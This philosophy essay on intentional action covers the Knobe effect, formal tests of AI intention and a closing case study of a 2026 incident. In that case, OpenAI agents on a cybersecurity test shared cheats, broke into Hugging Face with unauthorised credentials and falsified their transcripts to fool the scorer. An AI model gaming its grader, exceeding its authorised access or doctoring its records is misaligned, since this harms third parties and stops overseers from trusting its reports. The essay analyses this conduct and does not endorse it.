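Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, thinks that morality doesn't explain the difference. On his view, people see the harm as a cost that the chairman knowingly incurs to make a profit, and they regard incurring a cost as intentional. They don't see the help as a cost, so they don't regard it as intentional. He tested the idea with two stories about Joe, a thirsty man who wants the largest smoothie available. In one, the cashier tells Joe that it comes in a commemorative cup, and in the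 other, that it now costs a dollar more. Joe says he doesn't care and buys it. Far more people say that he intentionally paid the extra dollar than that he intentionally got the cup.

Nobody thinks paying an extra dollar is immoral, so this is hard for Knobe to explain. But the dollar may not be a side-effect. Joe gets his smoothie by paying for it, and almost everyone agrees that people take the means to their ends intentionally.

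Machery also has trouble with the city planner, who knowingly accepts the lost jobs as a cost of cleaner air. Ron Mallon raised the opposite problem with a case in which a terrorist leader wants to bomb a nightclub to kill Americans and learns that the bomb will harm Australians too. The leader says that harming Australians would be a good thing, but that he doesn't care about it. People still say that he harmed the Australians intentionally, though he sees their deaths as a small bonus and not a cost. Machery could reply that *we* see the deaths as a cost, but then his explanation begins to look like Knobe's.

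A third explanation appeals to norms, which need not be moral. In *Norms and the Knobe effect*, Holton points to a difference between intentionally breaking a norm and intentionally following it. A driver who is late and knows he is speeding breaks the limit intentionally, even if he has no interest in breaking it. But a driver who is under the limit only because he is stuck in traffic does not intentionally obey it. To do that, he would have to be keeping his speed down because of the limit. If there is a norm against harming the environment, the chairman intentionally violates it just by going ahead when he knows about the harm. In the story where he helps the environment, he doesn't intentionally conform to the norm, since it had no influence on him.

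The best evidence for this comes from another experiment by Knobe. A company director in Nazi Germany adopts a plan purely for profit, knowing that it will violate a law that helps the regime identify people by race. Most people say that he violated the law intentionally. If the plan will instead comply with the law, most deny that he complied intentionally. People therefore call the good outcome, breaking the law, intentional. Knobe has suggested that people may react to lawbreaking as bad before they consider what the law was for, but Holton's explanation doesn't need this assumption.

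Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo also think that norms are responsible, but for a different reason. We learn little about someone when he follows a norm, because most people would have done the same, but when he breaks one we learn that he wanted something enough to break it, or did not mind doing so. According to the survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they hold that violating a norm matters even if the norm is not a moral one. In their experiments, people also judged side-effects that broke a mere convention to be more intentional than side-effects that conformed to one.

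If Uttich and Lombrozo are right, the chairman is less of a threat to accounts based on wants and beliefs than he first seemed. The concept of intentional action would still be about the agent's mind, and people would use norms as evidence about it. Uttich and Lombrozo can also account for the planner, because his regret is direct evidence of what he minds. The planner is harder for Holton to explain. If there is a norm against putting people out of work, the planner knowingly breaks it, and on Holton's view feeling terrible should make no difference. Neither account helps with Joe, because paying an extra dollar for a drink breaks no norm, unless we set his case aside on the grounds that he paid the dollar as a means to getting the drink.

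Fred Adams and Annie Steadman doubt that the experiments reveal anything about the concept of intentional action. They argue that if you say the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, you seem to be excusing him. People don't want to excuse him, so they say he harmed it intentionally, whatever they think "intentionally" strictly means.

Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle provided some of the best evidence for a view of this kind. When they let people choose between several descriptions of what the chairman did, including that he harmed the environment "knowingly", people rarely picked "intentionally". Knobe's participants could only answer yes or no, and some of them may have said "yes" because they had no other way to say that the chairman knew what he was doing.

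Yet few people would blame the director for violating a Nazi law, so they would have nothing to excuse and no reason to avoid saying that he did it unintentionally. The German survey raises another doubt, because the 110 people who denied that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally still gave him an average of 3.7 points of blame on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.3 from those who thought he did. They evidently didn't think their answer cleared him. But they were fewer than a tenth of those who read the story, and may have been the very people who don't hear "not intentionally" as an excuse.

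The same survey also counts against the idea that blame drives the whole effect. Managers were more likely than other people to say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but they did not blame him more. Similarly, first-generation immigrants were more likely than native Germans to say that he *helped* it intentionally, but they did not praise him more. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude that "one true explanation almost certainly does not exist". That conclusion is too strong, because people who reason the same way could still disagree if they have different expectations about what companies owe the environment.

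Norms seem to explain more of these cases than costs or excuses do, but Guglielmo and Malle's result should make us cautious about all the explanations. If many people who say "intentionally" would rather have said "knowingly", their answers may show only that the strategic bomber knows he will kill the children, which nobody disputed. They don't show that he kills them intentionally.

### Intending the harm, and the reason for it

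In later studies by Knobe and by Hugh McCann, far fewer people agreed that it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment than that he harmed it intentionally. Bratman would expect this, because the chairman has no plan that requires environmental damage, and he wouldn't look for another way to cause it if the program turned out not to cause any.

It is harder to say whether the harm has anything to do with his reasons. Nobody thinks he started the program because it would harm the environment. But we can also ask for his reason for harming it, as we asked for the man's reason for alerting the prowler. Knobe found that people are more comfortable with "The chairman harmed the environment in order to increase profits" than with "The chairman helped the environment in order to increase profits".

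This is surprising, since "He alerted the prowler in order to turn on the light" sounds wrong. C1 doesn't clearly support either sentence about the chairman. He wants profit and believes *starting the program* will bring it. We don't learn from either story whether he thinks the effect on the environment will contribute. If it will, because clean or dirty factories are cheaper to run, his wish for profit could rationalize helping or harming equally well.

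People may not be attributing to the chairman a reason he lacks. "In order to" often introduces what someone gained by accepting a loss. If a woman sells her house at a loss in order to pay her debts, the loss does nothing to pay them. "He harmed the environment in order to increase profits" may likewise be true as a remark about what he was willing to sacrifice. The sentence about helping can't be read this way, because helping the environment is not normally a sacrifice. Machery's explanation works better here than for the planner or the terrorist.

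The excuse explanation is weaker. Rejecting "He harmed the environment in order to increase profits" does not seem to excuse the chairman, so a wish to blame him gives people little reason to accept the sentence.

### An artificial agent in the chairman's place

People's answers about the chairman depend on what they think he cares about and which norms apply to him. Both are less obvious when a machine makes the decision. Whether artificial agents really have intentions is a separate question from whether people talk as though they do.

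Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 participants a story about an agent that knowingly risks causing substantial harm. The agent was a human, a group or an AI-controlled robot, and either the harm occurred or nothing bad happened. Participants judged how wrong the action was, how much blame the agent deserved, whether the agent had been reckless and whether it had wanted to inflict harm.

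Participants gave fairly similar answers for all three agents. Some might have meant only that the robot "knew" about the risk the way a thermostat "knows" the temperature, so Stuart and Kneer let them say that the robot had such states only metaphorically. Participants were unwilling to do so. But people may not be consistent about this. In a study by Jaime Banks that Stuart and Kneer describe, about 60 per cent of participants said, when asked directly, that a particular robot had no mind.

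Surprisingly, people blamed the artificial agent less when the harm occurred than when nothing happened. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people are implicitly aware of the risk that blaming the robot for real damage would let the humans behind it escape responsibility.

*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) reports a related experiment in which an AI system takes a risk. People attributed more mental states to the system, and blamed it more, when they considered it more cognitively sophisticated.

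These experiments resemble Knobe's harm story, but they don't reproduce his comparison between harm and benefit. The robot sometimes causes harm but never a benefit, and participants judge its recklessness and desires rather than whether it acted "intentionally". To test for the asymmetry, we would have to put a robot in both of the chairman's stories and ask whether it harmed or helped the environment intentionally.

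The rival explanations predict different results for such a test. If people call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman, the gap should shrink for a machine they don't think deserves blame. If they call it intentional because it violates a norm, the gap should persist as long as they think machines ought to respect that norm. On Machery's view, the gap should depend on whether people see the harm as a cost to be weighed against the profit, even if the machine puts no value on the environment.

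*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) examines who people think caused a harm when a person and an AI system were both involved. In one version of an experiment, the AI tells a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person does so. In another, it tells the person only to make money, and the person decides to hack the banks. These versions reverse the roles in an earlier experiment, where the human gave the instructions, so we can compare how people judge a human and a machine that make the same contribution. The comparison covers only judgments about causing the harm, and a machine that asks for money without mentioning banks may have helped to cause a robbery without bringing it about intentionally.

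In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), several language models rated how intentional the side-effects were in 80 moral scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 10. Models with only their initial training, which teaches them to predict text, gave good and bad side-effects similar ratings. After further training, called finetuning, the gap between the ratings was larger in every model. Human participants in another study rated bad side-effects 7.62 on average and good ones 4.47.

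If the asymmetry were part of how people use the word "intentionally", we might expect a model to pick it up from ordinary text, without finetuning. If such a model instead treated harm and help alike, that would be some support for Adams and Steadman, who think the asymmetry comes from what people want to convey and not from the word's meaning. But a model that has learned only to continue text may also be bad at giving ratings on a scale, and then we would learn very little about the word from its even-handed ratings.

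## The robot surgeon: formal tests of what an artificial agent intended

People who say that a robot wanted to cause harm may be wrong. To learn what a person was aiming at, Anscombe would ask "Why?" and consider whether the answer fits the rest of what the person does. A program that plays a video game can't answer, and a chatbot's answer may have little to do with whatever produced its behaviour. Several computer scientists have therefore tried to define intention so that we can test for it without asking the agent.

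### Outcomes that were coming anyway

Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow whatever she did, she would no longer want to water them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) bases a definition of intention on this idea. Suppose an agent does *a* and the outcome is *o*. The agent intended to cause *o* if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to bring about *o*.

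They apply this to Ashton's example of a robot surgeon. The patient has a brain tumour and will certainly die without an operation. With one, he will probably still die, but he has a chance. The robot operates and the patient dies. The operation was a cause of his death, yet we would not say that the robot meant to kill him.

Ward and colleagues give no figures, so suppose that survival is worth 100 to the robot, death is worth 0, and one operation in ten succeeds. Operating then has an expected value of 10, and withholding has a value of 0. If we guarantee that withholding leads to death, nothing changes, because it would lead to death anyway. The robot would still operate, so it did not intend the death. If we guarantee that withholding leads to survival, the robot has no reason to operate, so a robot that saves its patient does so intentionally.

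A foreseen side-effect doesn't count as intended on this definition, even if it is certain. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurers were going to pay him anyway. Means do count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If someone guaranteed one of these steps, the robot could skip it, so it intends them all. Bratman would distinguish the two bombers in the same way, since the terror bomber needs the deaths and the strategic bomber does not.

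### The light switch in numbers

We can apply Ward and colleagues' test to the man at the light switch, though they don't discuss him. Suppose light is worth 10 to him, the prowler's alarm 0, and staying still 0. Flipping the switch is then worth 10. If the light were certain to come on by itself, staying still would also be worth 10, so he intended the light. If the prowler were certain to become alarmed anyway, staying still would remain worth 0, so the man did not intend to alert him.

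Now suppose he also wants to scare the prowler away, and this is worth 4. To keep the two outcomes separate, imagine that the prowler can't see the light but will hear the click of the switch. Flipping the switch is now worth 14. Staying still is worth 10 if the light is guaranteed and 4 if the alert is guaranteed. Since neither guarantee makes staying still worth 14, the simple test implies that the man intended neither outcome, although he flipped the switch to achieve both.

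*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) deals with the same problem. In its example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Sibella is going to have lunch with his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. If Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing, he intends to kill only Rufus, since he would plant the bomb even if it could not hurt Sibella. But suppose each death is worth 50. Louis would then plant the bomb even if one of them were about to die anyway, because it would still kill the other. If we tested each death separately, we would have to say that he intended neither.

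The solution is to guarantee several outcomes at once. We look for a set of outcomes Y such that

value of *a* ≤ value of the alternative, with everything in Y guaranteed

and such that no smaller part of Y would do. The agent intended an outcome if it belongs to some set like this. Leaving the bomb at home is worth 50 to Louis with one death guaranteed and 100 with both, so Y contains both deaths and he intended both. Similarly, staying still is worth 14 to the man at the switch if we guarantee the light and the alert together.

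Y has to be as small as possible because otherwise we could add any side-effect to it. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and none of these alone would be enough to make her give. She also ends up on the mailing list for the charity's newsletter. Guaranteeing her the newsletter along with the three outcomes she wants makes no difference to her, so she did not intend to get it.

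### Luck and loss of control

The full definition in Ward and colleagues' paper also allows for chance. They imagine a spy who sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes a signal gets lost and a submarine heads in a random direction. If it happens to enter the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted but did not intentionally cause it. The definition therefore guarantees an outcome only when the agent's choice has to bring it about.

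On this point Ward and colleagues criticize Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who say that an agent intends the best possible values of the variables it is trying to affect. Suppose a program recommends videos and its only goal is to keep people watching. The best outcome for the program is a user who falls asleep with the app running, which the program cannot cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the program intends the user to "watch" only by falling asleep, while Ward and colleagues' definition implies that it intends the user to watch only when the user does so because of its recommendations.

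Ward and colleagues also prove that, on their definition, an agent's decision must cause the intended outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They don't mention Davidson's gunman, but this requirement seems to give the right result for him. His model contains no pigs, so in it a shot that misses doesn't kill anyone. This is close to Armstrong's answer, that the death must come about roughly as the gunman reasoned it would.

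Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Davidson's climber had no alternative by the time he let go of the rope, and that nobody intends an action that was the only one open to him. They are right that he didn't intend to let go, but their definition gives that result only if whoever builds the model notices that his nerves had taken away his choice and leaves out the option of holding on.

### When the light causes the alert

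In the usual version of the story, the prowler sees the light. This changes the calculation, because guaranteeing the light also guarantees whatever the light causes. The table covers both versions, plus a third case in which the man doesn't care about having light and only wants the prowler gone.

| What the outcomes are worth | Flipping | Staying still, light guaranteed | Staying still, alert guaranteed | Staying still, both guaranteed | What he intended |
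|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light 10, alert 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | The light |
| Light 10, alert 4 (the click alerts the prowler) | 14 | 10 | 4 | 14 | Both |
| Light 10, alert 4 (the light alerts the prowler) | 14 | 14 | 4 | 14 | The light |
| Light 0, alert 4 (the light alerts the prowler) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Both |

The last two rows are strange when compared. A man who only wants to scare the prowler intends to scare him, and intends to turn on the light as a means of doing so. If he also wants light to read by, he no longer counts as intending to scare the prowler, even though he wants to scare him just as much as before.

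Neither paper contains these sums, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report the same problem in the case of a student who studies for an exam. Good grades are worth 10 to her, the job they will get her is worth another 10, and studying subtracts 1. If the grades are guaranteed, the job follows and she has no reason to study. If only the job is guaranteed, she still studies to get the grades. The test therefore wrongly concludes that she intends to get good grades but not the job.

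They solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. We can then guarantee the accomplishment and the job without the grades. She would rather not study only if both were guaranteed, so she intends both. We can do the same for the man at the switch by separating the light from his being able to read. Being able to read is worth 10 to him and the alert is worth 4, and he needs both guaranteed before staying still is as good as flipping the switch. He therefore intended to scare the prowler after all, even though nothing about him has changed and we have only added what he wanted the light for.

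The verdict also depends on which alternatives we compare with the agent's choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. If we compare the job only with staying unemployed, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intended only to impress her, which is reasonable because he would have earned the money either way. The example resembles the case of the man who flips the switch with his elbow, whose reason depends on whether we ask why he flipped it or why he used his elbow.

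More seriously, the definitions cover Davidson's C1, which says what could count as a reason, but not C2, which says that the reason must cause the act. Suppose a man would be glad to see the prowler go but flips the switch only because he wants to read. If we measure his utilities by what he would like to happen, they are the same as those of the man who acts for both reasons, so any test that uses only utilities and beliefs has to treat the two men alike. We could separate them by giving a utility of 0 to a wish that played no part in the decision, but we would already have to know which reason moved him to assign that number.

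### What a court would ask

Ashton wanted definitions of intent that a court might accept for an algorithm, and took the criteria from English and American law. As in the law for people, an agent can intend the means to its goal as well as results that are unlikely, and its intent depends on what it foresaw. Ward and colleagues' definition agrees with Ashton's on these points but differs on side-effects. Under Ashton's, a man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, but under counterfactual definitions such as Ward and colleagues', he does not intend them at all.

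This matters for machines because Ashton expects that an algorithm not actively aiming at a crime will more often do harm as a side-effect of pursuing something else, perhaps through lack of common sense. Oblique intent may also be easier to prove, since a court needs to know only that the algorithm had some goal and foresaw the harm as almost certain. It doesn't always need to know what the goal was.

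For direct intent, Ashton requires that the agent had a choice, could observe the result, foresaw that its action might cause it and aimed at it. The last condition is easy to meet, because an agent that did not explicitly aim at a result still counts as aiming at it if another available action was, by its own estimate, less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this with the example of someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. The condition also correctly implies that the robot surgeon did not aim at the patient's death, because withholding the operation would have made death more likely.

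But suppose the robot replaces a patient's hip, knowing that one patient in a thousand dies of the operation. Leaving the hip alone would have been safer, so if the patient dies, the robot apparently intended the death. The man who knows that his light will alert a prowler would also directly intend the alert, since he could have stayed in the dark. Ashton notes a version of this problem, that a self-driving car that always chose the safest action might never leave the garage. The condition could be useful for designing cautious machines if we balanced it against the machine's task, but it counts far too many outcomes as ones the agent aimed at.

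Ashton hopes that courts will be able to inspect an algorithm to see which outcomes it predicted, which they can't do with a defendant's mind. But some algorithms may not contain such predictions. Programs trained by "model-free" reinforcement learning, which have mastered several games, learn which actions bring rewards without explicitly predicting what those actions will lead to.

### Measuring how hard an agent tries

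Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, avoids asking what an agent believes or values. The method starts with a model of the agent's surroundings and the rule by which it chooses its actions. A technique called probabilistic model checking then calculates three probabilities for an outcome: the highest that any available way of acting would give it, P_max, the lowest, P_min, and the one that the agent's own way of acting gives it, P_agent. From these come two measures:

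agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much difference the agent could make. The intention quotient measures how far the agent used that power to bring the outcome about, from 0 if it did as little as possible to 1 if it did as much as possible. A high quotient is evidence that the agent was aiming at the outcome, and the evidence is stronger if agency is high. Cano Córdoba treats a high quotient only as evidence, because an agent acting at random might get one by chance.

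With the figures above, the robot surgeon's patient dies with probability 1 if the robot does nothing and 0.9 if it operates. It operates, so its quotient for the death is 0. This correctly suggests that it was not trying to kill him, but the evidence is weak because its agency is only 0.1.

The light switch case is harder for this method. If flipping the switch is certain to produce both the light and the alert, and staying still is certain to produce neither, then the man's quotient and his agency are both 1 for each outcome. These values are the same whether he wants to scare the prowler, doesn't care about him, or would much rather not disturb him.

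Varying the circumstances would help. Suppose the curtains are closed, so the prowler will notice the light only if the man opens them. If the man flips the switch but leaves the curtains closed, his quotient is still 1 for the light but 0 for the alert. Bratman's test for the strategic bomber works the same way, since the bomber does not adjust his aim when the children run to a shelter.

Cano Córdoba builds such variations into the method, which is meant for investigating accidents. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. A parked truck hid the pedestrian, and a puddle made the road slippery. If the evidence from the accident itself is too weak, investigators keep the movements of the car and the pedestrian the same, change details such as the truck and the puddle, and recalculate both measures. They compare the car only with reasonable alternatives, which excludes, for example, a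 car that stops when nobody is near. They also have to decide how high or low the quotient must be before they draw a conclusion. Cano Córdoba points out that they could set a stricter threshold for a criminal conviction than for a civil claim.

### A coin, a banana and an explosive

To test trained systems, Ward and colleagues need a version of their definition that does not mention the agent's utilities, which may be unknown. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent then acts differently. If it does, it intended the outcome. They prove that this test agrees with the utility-based definition if the agent makes the best choice however its surroundings are changed, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

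Their first case is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Earlier researchers had trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and another on levels where it could be anywhere. On an ordinary level, both programs run right and get the coin. If the coin is directly in front of them instead, the first program still runs to the end of the level, but the second does not. So the second program intended to get the coin and the first did not.

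This is the most convincing of Ward and colleagues' tests, because we can move the coin without changing much else, and the two programs look the same until we do. Strictly, they should also have checked every set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, but they say this is not feasible. They conclude only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first program to run to the end.

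Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user asks whether to chew some aspirin for a suspected heart attack, and GPT-4 says to call an ambulance and not to treat the problem alone. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

In another test, GPT-4 is told to make the user say "banana". It drops hints about a long yellow fruit. If the user mentions a banana first, it agrees that a banana is a good idea, but if the user mentions an apple, it keeps hinting. So it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple". When GPT-4 is told that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tries to get the user to say "monkey" and then "banana", as we would expect if it intended the first word as a means to the second.

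The last test went less well. GPT-4 translates French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refuses when the user adds "I already know how to make C-4". Since it changed its behaviour once the outcome was guaranteed, the test implies that it had intended the user to learn how to make C-4.

Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case the test is wrong and GPT-4 did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives. Or it may have known what it was translating, and the mention of C-4 led it to give more weight to being harmless and less to being helpful. In that case, they say, it may have intended the result.

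A simpler problem with the experiment is that the added sentence both guarantees the outcome and names the explosive, and either could have caused the refusal. A control would be a user who says that the instructions are for C-4 and that he does *not* know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused him too, we could not infer from its refusals whether it had intended the user to know. The heart attack test has a milder version of this problem, because an approaching ambulance guarantees that help will come but may also change the best advice.

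The tests on GPT-4 are demonstrations with a handful of prompts, and Ward and colleagues don't say how often each answer would recur. They treat any difference in meaning between two answers as a change in the model's policy, though they acknowledge that a language model's answers can depend on small details of wording. Their definition also covers only a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy, and they leave agents that make several decisions to future work. We can therefore conclude little from the results about later models, especially those that act over many steps.

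### Variables and descriptions

Ward and colleagues compare the translation with a story that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also use. A nephew is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes him so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In the nephew's model of the world, the pedestrian's death and his uncle's death are two outcomes, though in an accurate model they are one. He wants only his uncle's death, so he intends to kill his uncle but not the pedestrian.

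Neither paper mentions acts under a description, but the variables here seem to serve the same purpose. Hamlet's model has a variable for the death of the man behind the arras, and it may have a separate one for the death of Polonius. Hamlet would not need to use his sword if the man behind the arras were certain to die anyway, but he would still use it if only the death of Polonius were guaranteed in his model. Under the definition, he can therefore have intended the first death and not the second, although only one man died, because the definition applies to variables in his model and not directly to events in the world.

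The parallel is imperfect because Davidson's descriptions apply to acts, while the variables stand for outcomes, such as the light being on. The definitions therefore work equally well whether we count flipping the switch and turning on the light as one action or two.

The modeller also chooses the variables. If the model is meant to show how the agent sees things, this choice can be wrong, just as we can be wrong about the description under which someone acted. With a person, we can rely on what he says and on a good idea of how people usually think. The verdict on GPT-4's translation depended on whether it had separate variables for "translate this passage" and "explain how to make C-4", and nobody knew whether it did.

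The choice of variables matters most when two outcomes are hard to separate. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley heading for five people. Someone can divert it onto a side track that loops back to the main line. A man is standing on the loop, and the trolley will stop when it hits him. If "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" are separate variables, the person who diverts it intends to hit him but does not intend to kill him, since guaranteeing his death would not stop the trolley. If the only variable is his death, the person intends to kill him. They think a single variable is right for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

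This is the closeness problem again, and the calculation does not solve it, because we have to decide how many variables there are before we can calculate anything. One possible rule is to use separate variables only for outcomes that could occur separately. But the man stuck in the cave could have died without being blown to bits, and could not have been blown to bits without dying. If the rule requires only that one outcome can occur without the other, his death has its own variable and the cavers did not intend it. If the rule requires this in both directions, a single variable covers his death and his being blown to bits, so the cavers intended both.

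Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's appeal to what the agent can imagine has an awkward consequence for machines. Suppose two robots divert the trolley onto the loop to save the five. The cruder robot uses a single variable for whether the man is hit and killed, while the more sophisticated one distinguishes the impact from the death. On their account, only the cruder robot intends to kill him. Yet both robots do the same thing for the same purpose, and the more sophisticated one better understands what will happen to him. Quinn's version of double effect treats the robots alike, because both deliberately use the man to stop the trolley.

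## The Hugging Face break-in: what were the agents doing it for?

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI afterwards shut down the model behind most of them and closed it even to its own researchers. Ward and colleagues could move the coin and run the same program again, but nobody could rerun these agents under changed conditions, so investigators had to work out what the agents were trying to achieve from records of what they wrote and did.

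### The test and the break-in

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An automated scorer then decided whether it had passed. Some of the software can't be attacked in the intended way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organization METR, says that ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30 to 40 per cent. Many agents therefore had impossible tasks, though nobody had planned this.

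OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, mostly to share ways of cheating. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face and obtained private data. The attack peaked on 11 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

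Early reports suggested that the agents wanted the answers to the test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions. Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In August, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, who had spent six days at OpenAI, judged instead that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

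The agents hardly needed to steal flags, because they could already produce them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents found a universal cheat within four hours. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the flag, and fail them if they hadn't used the intended weakness. They spent the next few days looking for a way to make a cheat look legitimate.

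The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI had not set up any such check. They could have passed by just submitting the flags. They were like Anscombe's man who keeps pumping to fill the cistern because he doesn't know that the pipe has burst. If they had known how the scorer worked, they would probably have left Hugging Face alone.

It is hard to describe the incident without saying that the agents believed and wanted things. Philosophers disagree about whether such statements are literally true, but we can first ask which beliefs and wants would fit the evidence.

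### Four steps and some other descriptions

Here are four descriptions of what a typical agent was doing during the attack:

- using Hugging Face's systems without permission
- looking for records of earlier test runs
- finding out how the scorer worked
- trying to get a passing score

If METR is right, these descriptions form a series like Anscombe's, in which each one answers "Why?" about the one before. The agents were also "doing their assigned task", but only in the sense that someone copying from a neighbour is taking an exam. Their instructions were to use only the intended weakness.

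On the rival account, there is no third step, and the agents looked for records of earlier runs because they wanted to copy a solution. What the agents did to Hugging Face is the same on both accounts, so we need other evidence to decide between them.

Some of this evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that these models write out as they work. METR had AI systems read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time and label every apparent motive:

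| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents had more than one motive, so these figures show the reasons an agent could have acted on (Davidson's C1), but not which reason moved it to act, as C2 requires. The analysis also tried to identify each agent's *main* motive. For about 60 per cent it was understanding or getting at the scorer, and for about 30 per cent, finding solutions or records of other attempts. But METR warns that these two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want a record of another attempt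 for what it revealed about the scorer. The investigators also had no time to check the labels carefully.

It is more telling that the agents carried on after they had worked out the flags. They had already guaranteed themselves that outcome, which came close to the situation in Ward and colleagues' test, so the flags were not all they were after. They may still have wanted worked solutions, which would have satisfied even a strict scorer. But many of them were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so they could hardly have expected to find solutions to steal.

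The agents' messages support the same conclusion. On 9 July, two days before the main attack, an agent handed its work over to another with the same task, explaining that it knew how to produce the flag but that the scorer was strict about how an agent had obtained it. Given the date, this can't have been an excuse made up after the attack. Still, agents send messages to influence one another. One agent urged another to give up its own chance of passing because this would "save hundreds", but that may be the reason it expected to persuade the other agent rather than its own reason for asking.

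Later, the agent that took over the work asked others to look for a link between Hugging Face's network and the software they were supposed to attack. They found none, and it seemed to lose interest. We would expect this from an agent that cared about Hugging Face only as a way to pass the test. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have reached the end of its run. The attack as a whole also slowed down when it produced nothing useful about the scorer. But this may be because many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, apparently shut down by something outside.

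### Knowing that it was a break-in

The chains of thought are evidence against Fortune's suggestion in July that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and found none that had concluded it was part of the test. One agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another refrained from shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

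So the agents could not have answered "Why are you breaking in?" by saying that they were unaware of it. Breaking in was also their means of getting the records, and on Anscombe's and Bratman's accounts, people intend the means they choose. Intending to break in doesn't require intending to do damage, so the Hugging Face employee who told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" may also be right.

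Fitzpatrick's test gives the agents no more of an excuse than it gives the cavers with the dynamite. The agents might say in their defence that they wanted only the data, and that the lack of permission was a side-effect. This defence has some support, since some of them had requested access to private datasets and a few had received it. But when they went into the systems anyway, using them without permission was what they were doing, not a further result that their action caused.

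A better example of a side-effect comes from the agents' attempts to falsify their own records. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators studied, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. In every case the investigators saw where an agent explained why it wanted to tamper with its transcript, it was trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But people also read the transcripts, so misleading the scorer and misleading the investigators could be one act. The reasons the agents wrote down explain that act only when it is described as misleading the scorer.

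It is less clear whether the agents broke in to help one another. Only 21 of the 100 gave this as a motive. In other projects, though, agents ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances of passing. One of them had plenty of time left but thought it had already spoiled its chances. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent prepared an experiment that would have helped the others learn about the scorer, but removed it minutes before submitting because of the risk to its own task. A researcher pointed out that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that joined the attack at another's request may have been following what it took to be an instruction.

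### How far the records can be trusted

The records were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

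OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, limited the number of direct quotations from the chains of thought and removed some details. The investigators still thought they had seen a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. They judged the falsified passages they knew of to be small, obvious tests, though a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find.

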